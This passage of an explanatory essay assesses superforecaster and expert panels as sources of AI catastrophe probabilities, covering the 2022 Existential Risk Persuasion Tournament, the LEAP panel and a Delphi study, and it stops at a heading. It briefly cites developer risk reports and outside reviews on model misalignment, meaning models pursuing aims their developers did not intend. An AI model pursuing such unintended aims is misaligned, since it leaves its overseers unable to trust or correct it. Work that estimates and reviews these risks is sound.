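# Superforecaster and expert panels as independent sources of AI catastrophe probabilities

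## What these panels are and why a regulator might want one

A forecasting panel on AI risk is a group of people who each estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, or human extinction, by a certain date. The organisers combine the answers into one figure or range, called the panel estimate. The best-known panels include both superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical and economic questions. Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of a relevant subject, such as AI, biosecurity or nuclear policy. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean the structured procedure for getting probabilities from either group. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, held a large tournament of this kind in 2022 and now puts questions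 to a standing panel in repeated waves.

A regulator could instead ask the developer, which has the models, including unreleased ones, and the internal safety evidence. Outsiders usually have neither, and much of the evidence will never be public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

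The developer also has an interest in the answer, and it isn't obvious whether a regulator should adjust the developer's estimate up or down to correct for that. In September 2026, weeks before Anthropic was to sell shares to the public, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team there, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) recounts that many people took this for a blunder and others for calculated fear marketing. Axios also pointed out that prominent figures in AI had said similar things for years, and Hubinger may well have been sincere.

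Official risk statements are more sober and mostly come in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states among its main claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (a model having aims its developer did not intend, across many situations) is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these to mean a 1% chance of the misalignment and a 20% chance that the safeguards fail, and would multiply them to get a risk of 0.2%. Another might take them to mean 5% and 40%, and would get 2%. A writer and a reader who attach different numbers to the words can therefore agree on every sentence and still differ tenfold on the risk.

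Outside review is of limited help. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined Anthropic's February case that the risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR agreed, but only because of later evidence, including its own evaluations. On Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

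Comparing one developer's statements with another's is harder still. At least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, but the risk thresholds in them were often implicit (update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). The frameworks also differ in how they define tiers of risk and how often they require tests (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cyber security. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on outcomes, and a model reaches it by adding expected harm on a severe scale. OpenAI's "High" threshold is based on abilities, such as automating an attack on a reasonably hardened target from start to finish. The same model can therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped the cyber category from its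 policy in February 2026, so it has no cyber threshold to compare with these two.

European and Californian rules call for assessments of catastrophic AI risks but leave the method largely undefined. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says regulators are left with qualitative descriptions and a variety of competing approaches.

Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as giving a 25% chance in September 2025 that things go "really, really badly". In a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. These figures aren't directly comparable. The panel was asked about an AI-caused event in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Amodei, as quoted, specified neither an event nor a date, and a world that goes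 really badly might be a durable dictatorship in which few people die. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) mistakenly reports his figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The mistake is understandable, because the interviewer had asked for a "p(doom)", which Axios explains as the probability that AI destroys humanity.

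Hubinger, by contrast, does disagree with the panel. If AI kills everyone within ten years, more than a tenth of humanity must die in one of the two five-year halves, so the extinction Hubinger had in mind would meet the panel's definition of a catastrophe, and would happen well before 2050. Anyone who gives that extinction a probability above 10% must give the panel's catastrophe at least the same probability, and 10% is already five times the panel's median. So part of the spread in public figures comes from wording and part from real disagreement, and a regulator can't tell the two apart without knowing exactly what question each person was answering.

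### A probability for something that has never happened

The panel's 2% is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects an AI catastrophe given what that person knows. An insurer can estimate the yearly chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but nobody can count AI catastrophes.

One way to make this precise is to imagine offering someone a choice of two lottery tickets with the same prize. One pays out if an AI catastrophe happens by 2050, and the other if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. If the person finds the tickets equally attractive when two of the balls are red, their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 2%. Degrees of belief still have to obey the rules of probability. For example, an AI catastrophe by 2050 can't be more probable than a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, or than an AI catastrophe by 2100. Checking these rules can reveal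 inconsistent beliefs, but two people can satisfy all of them and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred.

Engineers can partly get round the problem by breaking a catastrophic failure into smaller events. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, did this for nuclear reactors, giving each event a probability and combining them logically to estimate the probability of the whole failure. Engineers can rely less on judgement this way because pumps and valves fail often enough to count. Jackson and colleagues take inspiration from the study but warn that the method assumes people can list the ways a system might fail in advance, which they can't do for general-purpose AI working in open-ended settings. Estimates for AI therefore have to rely more on judgement than estimates for reactors do.

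The usual first test of a forecaster's judgement is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, of the events they give a 10% chance, about 10% happen, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated, but their forecasts won't show which days are more likely to be wet. A good forecaster must also give higher probabilities to the events that go on to happen.

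The test becomes very slow when the probabilities are small. For example, one forecaster might give 2% to each of 100 unrelated events and another might give 0.2%. The chance that none of the events happens is 13% if 2% is right and about 82% if 0.2% is right. So if none happens, the evidence favours the lower forecaster by roughly six to one, which is useful but far from decisive. AI catastrophe is a single question, so a panel gives a regulator a record on other questions, together with an argument that the skill carries over.

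Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events and that the tournament's numbers might be too high or too low. He argued that they were still worth collecting because people in policy debates already rely on such probabilities without stating them, and publishing a set gives everyone specific numbers to dispute.

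### Where superforecasters come from

The idea of choosing forecasters by record goes back to Tetlock's work in the 1980s. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock then collected checkable political and economic predictions from a widening range of experts and waited to see whether they came true. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reported that the specialists had barely beaten random guessing.

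The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's entry in a series of government-funded forecasting tournaments, produced more hopeful results. According to Karger, the pooled forecasts of ordinary volunteers were as accurate as those of experts in some domains, and perhaps more accurate. Some individuals stood out for their accuracy, and Tetlock and Dan Gardner described them in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, which made the term "superforecaster" familiar.

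The Forecasting Research Institute maintains an accuracy index on which a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 50 and an infallible one scores 100. Harford reports that a typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and an ordinary human forecast averages 62.8. Superforecasters have a real advantage, but both scores are far from 100. The questions being scored are also not much like those about AI catastrophe, because they can be marked right or wrong before long, such as whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire.

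Karger also conceded that the early tournaments tested accuracy and largely ignored the quality of people's explanations. An official who has to defend a decision will find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers recruited online, and easier to rely on analysts who can explain the mechanisms behind it. Even an accurate panel will probably disappoint the people who paid for it if it delivers only a median.

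### Two senses of "independent"

People who call an estimate independent may mean that the estimator has no stake in the developer and takes no orders from it. Anthropic has this institutional independence in mind when it requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company.

It comes in degrees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and none had the right to approve the published text. But any of the four could have withdrawn silently until it approved the use of its non-public information, and all could redact that information. METR also acknowledged that it needs good working relationships with the companies, and that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions, and there is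 no reason to doubt its good faith. A panel of outsiders simply has less to lose, because it needs no developer's permission to answer a question. (A panel that seats developers' staff, or spends their money, gives some of this advantage back.)

In the statistical sense, two estimates are informationally independent if their errors are unrelated, so that one being too low doesn't make the other more likely to be too low. This independence makes it worthwhile to ask many people. Suppose n panellists make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two panellists' errors is ρ. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) people with unrelated errors. For 100 panellists, that is about nine people if the correlation is 0.1 and about two if it is 0.5.

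Panellists' estimates are quite likely to be highly correlated, since most panellists read the same public documents, many of which come from the developers. METR found that Anthropic's February report, in summarising a staff survey, had counted a missing response as a negative one. The error was small, but everyone who relied on that summary would have repeated it, and averaging their estimates would not have removed it. Reviewers can also depend on the developer's account. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked solely from the company's internal version of that report. If such a review and the company both rate the risk as "low", the regulator does not have two fully independent opinions.

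More of one kind of independence tends to mean less of the other. Outsiders who owe the developer nothing may know little beyond what it has chosen to publish. Evaluators with access can discover what the developer missed or left out, but their access is on terms the developer has agreed to.

### Three senses of "comparable"

A regulator who oversees several companies will want figures that are comparable between developers. Panels have no advantage in providing them. The 2% is a probability for all AI worldwide, and it doesn't show whether one company's models are more dangerous than another's. The organisers would have to ask about each developer separately, using the same harm and the same date, and the panellists would need to know enough about each to give different answers. Evaluators with access are better placed to compare developers, but METR tried not to invite comparisons between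 the four companies in its pilot.

Panels are better suited to tracking how estimates change over time. Karger compared them to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected expectations about inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. A change in the answers to such a survey can be informative even if no single answer is very accurate, provided the organisers keep the wording fixed and the membership reasonably stable. Developers' own statements are less consistent. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, so "low" does not mean quite the same thing in that report as in the one before it.

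The remaining comparison, between AI and other hazards, matters to any government deciding how much attention AI deserves next to pandemics or nuclear war. Developers' frameworks are of little use for it. Most of them compare a new model with existing AI systems, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which risks letting danger grow through a series of small increases that each seem acceptable. A panel can estimate the risk from AI and the risk from all causes on the same scale. The experts who gave 2% for AI catastrophe by 2050 gave 4.2% for a catastrophe of that size from any cause. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert attributes roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is slow, and about two-thirds if it is rapid.

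These shares may be more reliable than the probabilities used to calculate them. If people exaggerate all small probabilities by the same factor, dividing one probability by another cancels that factor. But the calculation assumes that panellists can distinguish AI catastrophes from other kinds. Some panellists doubted this, arguing that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine.

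The 2022 tournament is the obvious precedent for anyone commissioning a panel to study. The organisers have to settle the wording of the question first, since no later step can repair it. They then choose the panellists and decide how to elicit, score and combine their answers. If the groups disagree, as they did in 2022, the organisers have to find out why and check how much weight each group's record deserves. They also have to compensate for the panellists' lack of access to the models and decide whether AI systems should do part of the forecasting. It makes sense to ask what a regulator can do with the resulting probability only after these steps.

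## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the summer of 2021, when people were arguing about who had foreseen the covid pandemic, Tetlock and Karger applied for a grant to run the tournament. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his personal estimates for the main threats to humanity, including one in ten for AI over the next century. Many people cited Ord's table, largely because few other estimates were available. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the others came from scattered reports and from a conference survey that respondents had answered quickly. These sources defined an AI disaster as anything from mild annoyance to human extinction, which made their estimates very difficult to compare. The organisers spent about six months writing their own definitions.

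### How the organisers ran it

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Published accounts differ on how many were superforecasters. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Bridget Williams, who did the same for the nuclear results, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's own table includes answers on AI from 88 superforecasters, more than her total of 80, so Williams's figures are probably correct and Hadshar's reversed.

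To find experts, the organisers wrote to academic labs, companies and think tanks, and asked their contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Research assistants then used applicants' publications and work history to judge who was an expert, and in which field. The organisers accepted more experts on AI than on climate change, for instance, because the tournament had more questions about AI.

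All participants had to estimate the risk of catastrophe and of extinction from several causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity, as in the 2026 survey, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as the cost of the largest AI training run, and could answer more. The main list left out engineered pathogens because the funders feared that discussing them would spread dangerous information. The organisers asked about them only in a one-off survey afterwards.

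In the first of the four stages, participants individually gave their forecasts and reasons before seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from every field mixed together, and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and asked for another revision. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Participants did all this in writing on an online platform, producing more than five million words.

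The organisers set aside part of the grant to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-run forecasts. They also paid cash to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Because a bonus payable in 2100 would not motivate anyone, they judged the long-run forecasts by reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other superforecasters and experts will answer.

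Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as "incentivized", which is easy to misread because the money depended on participants' predictions of other people's answers. Participants gave their own estimates of the long-run risks separately, with no reward for accuracy, and Karger said that the institute's report mainly used these estimates. The 2100 figures still have some value as the considered opinions of people who had spent months on the subject.

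### What the two groups predicted

The table gives each group's median answer, from 88 superforecasters and from 29 or 30 AI experts, depending on the question.

| AI risk | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median as a multiple of superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
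| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The ratio between the two groups' estimates is largest for the nearest date. The 200-fold gap on extinction by 2030 deserves little weight, because the superforecasters' figure is one in a million and few people have a feel for the difference between that and one in 100,000. The gap for 2050 is harder to dismiss. The medians for 2050 and 2100 imply that superforecasters placed less than a tenth of this century's risk of AI extinction before 2050, while experts placed more than a third of it there. For a government planning for the next 25 years, the ratio between the groups' estimates is therefore larger than the usual comparison for 2100 suggests.

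The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median expert's probability of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 as 20%, and of extinction as 6%. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Subtracting the AI figures from the experts' totals doesn't give the risk from everything else, because the totals come from experts in every field and the AI figures only from AI experts.

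The same group of superforecasters estimated both the individual risks and the total, so the two can be roughly compared. Their median probabilities of catastrophe by 2100 were 4% for nuclear war, 2.13% for AI, 1.8% for pathogens and 0.05% for natural causes other than disease. These add up to about 8%, reasonably close to their 9% total. For extinction, the same causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% total. Medians don't have to add up, and some superforecasters may have had other dangers in mind. But many people also write 1% when they mean "very unlikely", so the extinction total is probably less reliable than the catastrophe total.

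The institute reports that, in percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Nuclear experts gave about a 0.5% chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 and superforecasters about 0.07%, a gap of less than half a point, compared with 2.6 points for AI extinction. As a ratio, however, the nuclear gap is about seven to one, nearly as wide as the gap on AI. Karger thinks the right measure depends on the use. Anyone multiplying the probability by the harm the disaster would cause should look at the ratio, because a tenfold difference in the probability makes a tenfold difference in the result. Someone who wants to keep the risk below 5% should look at percentage points.

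Superforecasters and experts agreed almost exactly on the risk of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids, putting it at about 0.004%. Both groups could draw on reasonable estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Karger had thought beforehand that experts might be more worried about everything, and this result counts against that. However, individuals who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological threats and nuclear war. They may have thought the world was fragile, or they may just have been gloomy, and Karger doesn't think the data are enough to tell which.

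Doubts about whether advanced AI would ever arrive explain only a little of the gap between the two groups' extinction forecasts. The median expert expected advanced AI, defined by a long list of capabilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2060. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something equally transformative, would exist by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The groups disagreed much more about what advanced AI would do. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before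 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

Superforecasters and experts nevertheless both thought AI deserved more attention. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception was a question in the post-tournament survey about how to divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything, where superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin, which would make their answers consistent.

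### Four months of debate

The organisers had hoped that debate would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together. The AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% in the private first stage to 3% at the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between the medians roughly halved in percentage points, while the ratio between them fell from twelve to about eight.

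Karger puts little weight even on this change. It is statistically significant if the forecasts are treated as independent, but teammates had been reading each other's arguments for months. The experts may also have been reacting to the news, since AI safety was getting more attention outside the tournament at the time. The organisers had collected too few early answers on the shorter-run questions to measure any movement, which Karger called a flaw of the project. In May 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their answers. They mostly didn't, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander's review on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

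In the team summaries that Hadshar collected, sceptics argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be extraordinarily hard, because an AI would have little reason to hunt down harmless isolated tribes and islanders. They also expected people to keep AI away from nuclear weapons and other critical systems, and noted that earlier predictions of advanced AI had failed. The other side replied that an AI might invent weapons nobody has thought of, that people would hand over control because it was efficient, and that safety research was falling behind. Participants could look up or test hardly any of these claims within four months.

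Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, described unproductive exchanges in which an expert would cite Ord's book as the basis for a forecast and a superforecaster would answer that one philosopher's opinion isn't evidence. In other exchanges, someone pointed out an overlooked fact and the other person updated. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, had one clear success of this kind when he recommended Judea Pearl's work on a mathematical theory of causality to a participant who found it a mystery how an AI could ever understand causality. The participant came to see the problem as perhaps solvable, but probably had other objections that never came up.

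In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents, who revise their probabilities exactly as the evidence warrants. They find it less puzzling if the participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how high other participants' long-run forecasts would be.

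This may well be right, but the first pattern also has an innocent explanation. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable than it was in 2022 should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The pattern is also weak evidence about the superforecasters, who changed their forecasts even less than the experts did.

Even ideal reasoners might not have converged. By Bayes' rule, a superforecaster who started at 0.5% would reach the experts' initial 6% only after seeing evidence about 13 times as probable if AI will cause extinction this century as if it won't. It is hard to think of any evidence available in 2022 that was this strong. People who started from different assumptions could therefore have listened carefully to each other for four months and still disagreed.

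### The people who best predicted others' answers

The organisers also compared participants by reciprocal scoring, which measures how well they predicted other people's answers. In both groups, those who did best tended to give lower risks. Among the AI experts, the top fifth had a median of 3% for catastrophe by 2100 and 0.24% for extinction. The catastrophe figure was a quarter of the median for all AI experts, and the extinction figure was less than a tenth. The top fifth of superforecasters had medians of 1.82% and 0.088%. If people who do well at this task also forecast the future more accurately, a regulator should lean towards the lower figures.

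One reason for caution is that the top fifth of the AI experts was five people. Another is that superforecasters did better than experts overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. As Hadshar notes, superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may just know what their friends think.

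The score may also penalise unusual opinions. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with a very high estimate will guess too high for everyone else and score badly, even if the estimate is correct. This would explain the overestimates that Karger and colleagues found among the strongest believers in AI risk. The short-run questions don't settle the matter either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about existential risk.

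### Complaints and replies

McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions. They asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Discussion had mostly stopped being productive after a couple of weeks, but the persuasion stages went on for nearly three months. McCluskey also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, but saw only a small fraction of the participants because of the team structure.

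McCluskey's description of the arguments affected how at least one reader used the results. Alexander had put the chance of AI extinction at 33% and felt some obligation to defer to a panel of experts and proven forecasters. After reading the description, he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he had lowered his estimate only to between 20% and 25%, still several times the AI experts' median. An official who reads the rationales may also defer less to the panel, or may defer more.

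Other participants complained about low effort. In comments under Hadshar's post, one recalled forecasters who, impossibly, thought an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050, and another forecaster who predicted that fewer than 100 humans would ever be born in the future. A second participant believed that the organisers had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster, and said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. These are a few people's memories of their own teams, and someone else found that the best discussions came in the later stages. Using the median gives some protection against absurd answers, because an extremely high forecast moves it no more than one slightly above the middle, but it can't make up for most of a team ignoring the debate.

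Even conscientious participants found the format tiring. One commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement that they had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics. Teammates often took more than a week to reply, and by then the participant had forgotten the reasoning and had to rely on notes. The participant said the team felt like a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and thought teams of three to five might have worked better.

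Karger acknowledged to Rodriguez and Harris that while some conversations were excellent, others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". But he said he had seen good and bad engagement from all the groups, and he pointed out that critics can say of any study that people should have thought for longer. He believed the tournament had obtained more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any other study of these topics. That is a fair defence of the tournament against other studies, but it doesn't show that the engagement was enough.

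Dropout was a more serious problem: 51% of the experts left early, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger agreed that this makes it hard to measure how far people changed their minds, since the experts who stayed may have differed from those who left. He was less worried about the final medians, because the people who stayed barely changed their forecasts and he thought those who left would have changed theirs little too. His assumption about those who left is difficult to check.

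The tournament would have had few AI experts even if nobody had dropped out. If the 30 who answered on catastrophe had been a random sample of all AI experts, a 95% confidence interval for the median among all of them would run from the tenth-lowest answer to the tenth-highest. That interval could be very wide on a question where informed people differ by factors of ten or more.

Karger described them as a convenience sample of people willing to give four months to the project, and the experts as a whole had much closer ties than the superforecasters to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously. Their median probability of AI catastrophe by 2050 was 5%, well above the 2% from the institute's 2026 panel. Either the different participants or the four years between the two could explain the drop.

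Two anonymous evaluators reviewed the institute's working paper in 2024 for The Unjournal, which commissions and publishes reviews of research. After the journal version came out, The Unjournal used the AI model Claude to compare the two versions against the evaluators' suggestions. According to Claude's comparison, some revisions might reflect the evaluators' comments, but the authors had not adopted several major suggestions, including a request for further statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that the evaluators or Claude might be wrong, or that the changes might be unwarranted, and invited the authors to respond. The request for more statistical inference seems sensible regardless, because a headline figure rests on only 30 people and readers need to know how much it might have changed with a different group of that size.

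Karger would change the design by asking fewer questions, giving more structure to arguments between people known to disagree, and drawing the experts from a defined population so that readers know whom they represent. For its next study, on nuclear risk, the institute dropped the four-month debate and set out to survey 100 experts, perhaps with a second survey later. Karger reasoned that experts' first answers were worth having without a debate, since participants in the tournament had hardly changed their minds.

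## Wording the question so that two numbers can be compared

The Forecasting Research Institute has moved from debates to surveys for AI as well. In June 2025 it started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is planned to run for three years with roughly monthly surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at the leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the surveys. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

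The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, produced the 2% figure for AI catastrophe by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked what the risk would be if AI progress up to 2030 were slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant to human workers, or rapid, so that it matched or surpassed the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

| AI catastrophe by | Overall | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
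|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2% | 10% |

Also in June 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported a far more alarming number. The team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise. There were three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk they said they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. For "dangerous capabilities", such as an AI's ability to deceive people or design weapons, the mean probability of catastrophic harm within five years was 21.5%.

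That is about seventy times the 0.3% that LEAP's experts gave for 2030. Most of the difference comes from differences between the questions, so it doesn't necessarily mean that one of the panels is badly wrong.

### How much harm

In the same wave, LEAP's experts estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Their median was 62%, about thirty times their estimate for an AI catastrophe by the same date. In 2022, the AI experts' figure for 2050 was only seven times the superforecasters'. The harm threshold can therefore change an estimate more than the choice of panel does.

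Superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance, slightly more than experts did, although in 2022 they had given catastrophe lower probabilities than experts had. Murphy and colleagues also found that the two groups mostly agreed in LEAP's first three waves, though experts expected slightly more AI progress. It is less clear whether they still disagree about catastrophe, because the institute's summary of the ninth wave gives those medians only for experts. If superforecasters' estimates haven't changed since 2022, the expert figure for 2030 is still thirty times theirs, while the one for 2050 has fallen to a little under three times theirs. A forecaster can consistently expect serious AI accidents and doubt that anything will kill 800 million people. Some of LEAP's forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one that large could happen.

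Saeri and colleagues' threshold is harder to summarise because their scale covers ten kinds of harm. An outcome counts as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, $100 billion of financial loss, a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. They concede that these may not be equally bad, and that a lasting authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Some experts may also have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

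An either/or threshold is met by a set number of deaths or a set amount of monetary damage. Dividing the money by the deaths gives a rough idea of what the threshold measures. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, uses this type of threshold, as does the dashboard of automated forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026.

| Threshold | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
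|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic" in Saeri and colleagues | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| One of the dashboard's thresholds | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| SB 53 | 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| LEAP's smaller event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

US government agencies have usually valued preventing one death at a little over $10 million. By that standard, the two limits in SB 53 are roughly equal. On the Delphi scale, AI could do $100 billion of damage long before it killed a million people, so the 21.5% probably reflects economic and political harm more than mass death. In LEAP's question, the limit of 50 deaths is much easier to reach than the $100 billion limit, which hardly matters.

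Organisers also have to say whether the harm must come from a single event. LEAP's question is about one event, while the Delphi experts rated the severity of harm over five years, and some added up losses across the whole economy in their written comments. Adding up losses makes $100 billion a fairly low threshold. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. At that rate, losses would pass $100 billion in five years, and LEAP's experts expect the yearly figure to more than double by 2031 even if AI progress is slow. An expert who added up losses like these and blamed AI for most of them could call catastrophic harm very likely without expecting any disaster.

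Even a question about a simple death toll needs careful wording. As worded in the institute's summary, LEAP's 10% threshold seems to count every death during the five years, whatever the cause. But about 60 million people die each year, so 3% to 4% of the people alive today will die within five years regardless of AI. Specifying additional deaths would be safer.

Either/or thresholds are easy to misuse once the number is public. The University of Queensland (2026) reported the results correctly, listing deaths, financial losses and the collapse of democracy as alternatives. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) presented the probability as a share of scientists, with one in five thinking that AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The mean would be about the same whether every expert had said 20% or a fifth had been certain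 and the rest had seen almost no risk.

The study's public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also calls a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" under most established frameworks for governing risk. The frameworks that Saeri and colleagues cite are American dam guidelines, which deal mainly with loss of life. It isn't obvious that the same tolerance should apply to a large financial loss in which nobody dies.

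### What counts as caused by AI

LEAP's experts were estimating the risk of a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", and the institute's dashboard uses the phrase "proximate cause". If a terrorist followed a chatbot's advice to make a pathogen that killed a billion people, one panellist might include the catastrophe because the terrorist could not have made the pathogen alone, while another might exclude it because a human released the pathogen. If both think this is the most likely route to catastrophe, they could agree about everything that is going to happen and still give very different probabilities.

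The simplest remedy is to give panellists a list of cases and say whether each one counts. The list should include a weapon that people made with AI's help, a war that began with an AI system's false warning, and a power grid that failed because its operators trusted a faulty model. A looser test, such as whether AI contributed at all, would avoid some arguments, but more and more disasters would meet it as AI spreads, even if AI were not becoming more dangerous.

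Saeri and colleagues explicitly defined "dangerous capabilities" to cover harm from malicious people, AI systems pursuing the wrong aims and malfunction. But they had a separate category for people using AI to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, to which experts gave 21.0%. They acknowledged that an AI helping to make a bioweapon could belong in both.

Because the categories overlap, their probabilities can't simply be added together. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. If these were 18 unrelated risks of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they were largely the same few disasters described differently, the chance might be little more than the 21.5% for the highest-rated category. The experts did not estimate this overall chance, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring from their results that it is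 high. LEAP's 0.3%, however, is for AI as a whole.

### The end date

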